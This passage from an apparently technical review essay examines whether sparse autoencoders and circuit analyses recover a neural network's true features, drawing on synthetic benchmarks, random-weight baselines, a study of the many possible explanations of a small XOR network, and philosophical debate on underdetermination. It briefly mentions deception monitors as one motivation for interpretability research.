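| Also uses a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of them match. Features in the synthetic data could have negative strengths. The ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents for each such feature, so it was bound to do badly on this data. The five-step encoder made the synthetic runs agree almost perfectly.

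On Pythia, the same design had the lowest error but also the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is optimisation, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums from a single dictionary. We would expect the same result in that case, because a more flexible encoder would have more ways to fit the activations.

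Training can also miss a true dictionary even when the data determine it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Such a dictionary almost certainly has a spark of 101, so codes with up to 50 active directions are unique. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

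When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most frequent ones. An SAE's failure to find clean features is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Plausible labels from a random network

Nobody has the true list of features for a real model, so researchers often check whether latents have sensible descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words made the latent fire.

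In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

This suggests that the SAEs were picking up structure in the text. A network with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, and multiplying $h = Dz$ by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code $z$. The nonlinear steps are harder to analyse, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments they preserved sparse structure and may have increased it. A latent can therefore fire on the word *Tuesday* even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

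The latents themselves did differ, with those in later layers responding to a wider range of words in trained models but still to only one or a few in random models. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't show what SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing there. They also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. For text, agreement between runs may be a better test, since it fell sharply on a random copy of GPT-2.

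Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They fixed either its encoder or its decoder directions at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probes that used a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on targeted edits to the model.

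The version with a limit of 0.8 is only partly random, because it allows a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, about 30 times what chance would typically give in this model. Even so, a test that barely separates trained SAEs from restricted ones can't show that the trained ones have learned the network's own features.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Researchers can check every candidate explanation in a small enough network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

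They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons of each as logic gates in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match only if replacing the neurons' values with those from another input changed the network's output exactly as making the corresponding change to the step changed the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

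Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

The first method has a loose standard. It counts a circuit even if the full network relies on other neurons, and it counts each workable threshold on a neuron's value as a separate interpretation. If a neuron has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on the four possible inputs, there are three places to put the threshold, even though the values are the same each time. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they also predict what happens under intervention.

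Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that such small networks may not represent language models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to XOR.

### Have current tools missed the true features?

*From superposition to sparse codes* makes the clearest case that true features exist and current tools miss them. It suggests that SAEs vary between runs because of weak encoders and poor optimisation, since sparse coding theory predicts unique features. The synthetic experiments support this, as the right features were present but only some methods found them.

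Research on images provides further support. Garfinkle and Hillar note that different algorithms, applied to different collections of photographs, keep finding short stripes, each with a particular position and angle. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that compressed small image patches to half their size with a random matrix. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. Correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the stripes, so the sparse code had survived the random compression, as features in superposition are supposed to.

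The best reply comes from Dorrell's proofs that even an ideal dictionary splits and absorbs features, since better encoders and longer training would only bring an SAE closer to that ideal. Defenders can answer that SAEs need a different objective, but the uniqueness theorems that support their position are about sparse codes, so they would need a new argument that the new objective's solution is unique and correct.

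The view that a true feature basis exists would be hard to defend if a method reliably recovered planted features, including correlated and nested ones, from synthetic data but still produced different dictionaries for the same language model at almost no reconstruction error. The five-step encoder's result on Pythia comes close to this pattern, but its reconstruction error is still too large for the result to count against the view.

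### Are the real units larger than directions?

Bhalla et al. and Gerasimov et al. suspect, in different ways, that many latents are arbitrary pieces of a manifold or a subspace. Nelson et al. similarly picture an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. This would explain why separate runs can divide the same space differently, and why single latents can be hard to interpret.

However, under the conditions of Nelson and colleagues' theorem, separate runs would find nearly the same patches, so the pieces of a curved surface don't have to be arbitrary. Larger units also have uniqueness problems, since the block-sparse featurizers varied between runs.

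This position would be less plausible if methods for finding whole subspaces, once researchers can train them well, gave results no more consistent across runs than those of ordinary SAEs. It would also be less plausible if most apparent curves turned out to be only a few separate points, as the weekday circle seems to be.

### Should we judge units by their use?

A third view is that it makes no sense to ask which units are correct without saying what they are for. Williams and colleagues defend a version of this. Méloux and colleagues describe it as a pragmatic stance, on which an explanation has to predict or control behaviour but doesn't have to be the only one that does. They trace it to philosophers of science such as Bas van Fraassen.

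They illustrate it with a dispute about interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing a subspace can produce the expected behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found this way can still be used to predict and control the model. A dormant pathway may be enough for controlling the model, but not for learning how it normally produces the behaviour.

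People can judge whether features are useful only on cases they have tried, but a deception monitor has to work in situations nobody has tested. One reason to want the network's own features is the hope that they will keep working there. The common benchmarks are also poor measures of usefulness, since partly random SAEs score well on them. A pragmatist can add harder and less familiar tests, but an explanation that passes every such test will be hard to distinguish from a true one.

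If one dictionary did best at every task, including tasks not used to choose it, that would be evidence against the pragmatic view, because the best explanation would be that the dictionary matched the way the network works. Existing comparisons have not found such a dictionary. On Pythia, the ordinary TopK SAE was best at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.293 for the design with the five-step encoder, but the five-step design was better at preserving the model's predictions.

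### Is explanation underdetermined in principle?

Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that no amount of evidence could single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar argument about explanations that agree on all the observed data. The XOR experiment is good support because the researchers had complete access to the network and still found rival algorithms that passed the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

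The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because physicists can translate each version of mechanics into the other. We could therefore regard them as one theory in two notations, much as a rotated network is the same network in other coordinates. In addition, the rival explanations of the XOR network passed only certain tests. If they assign the same step to different neurons, researchers can disable those neurons and see how the network's behaviour changes.

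Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Underdetermination is also different from difficulty. A network could have exactly one correct explanation that nobody can find or verify in a reasonable time, just as a dictionary has a definite spark even when no one can calculate it. Shi and colleagues make a related distinction between recovering a feature's value when its direction is known and identifying the direction itself.

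A stricter test, fixed in advance, could refute the claim of underdetermination for small networks by leaving exactly one explanation for each network that researchers can search completely. If the test still left only one as the networks grew, the claim would become hard to defend for large networks too. The existing results don't show whether this would happen in language models, because ambiguity increased with network size but decreased with the number of tasks, and language models are far larger and perform far more tasks.
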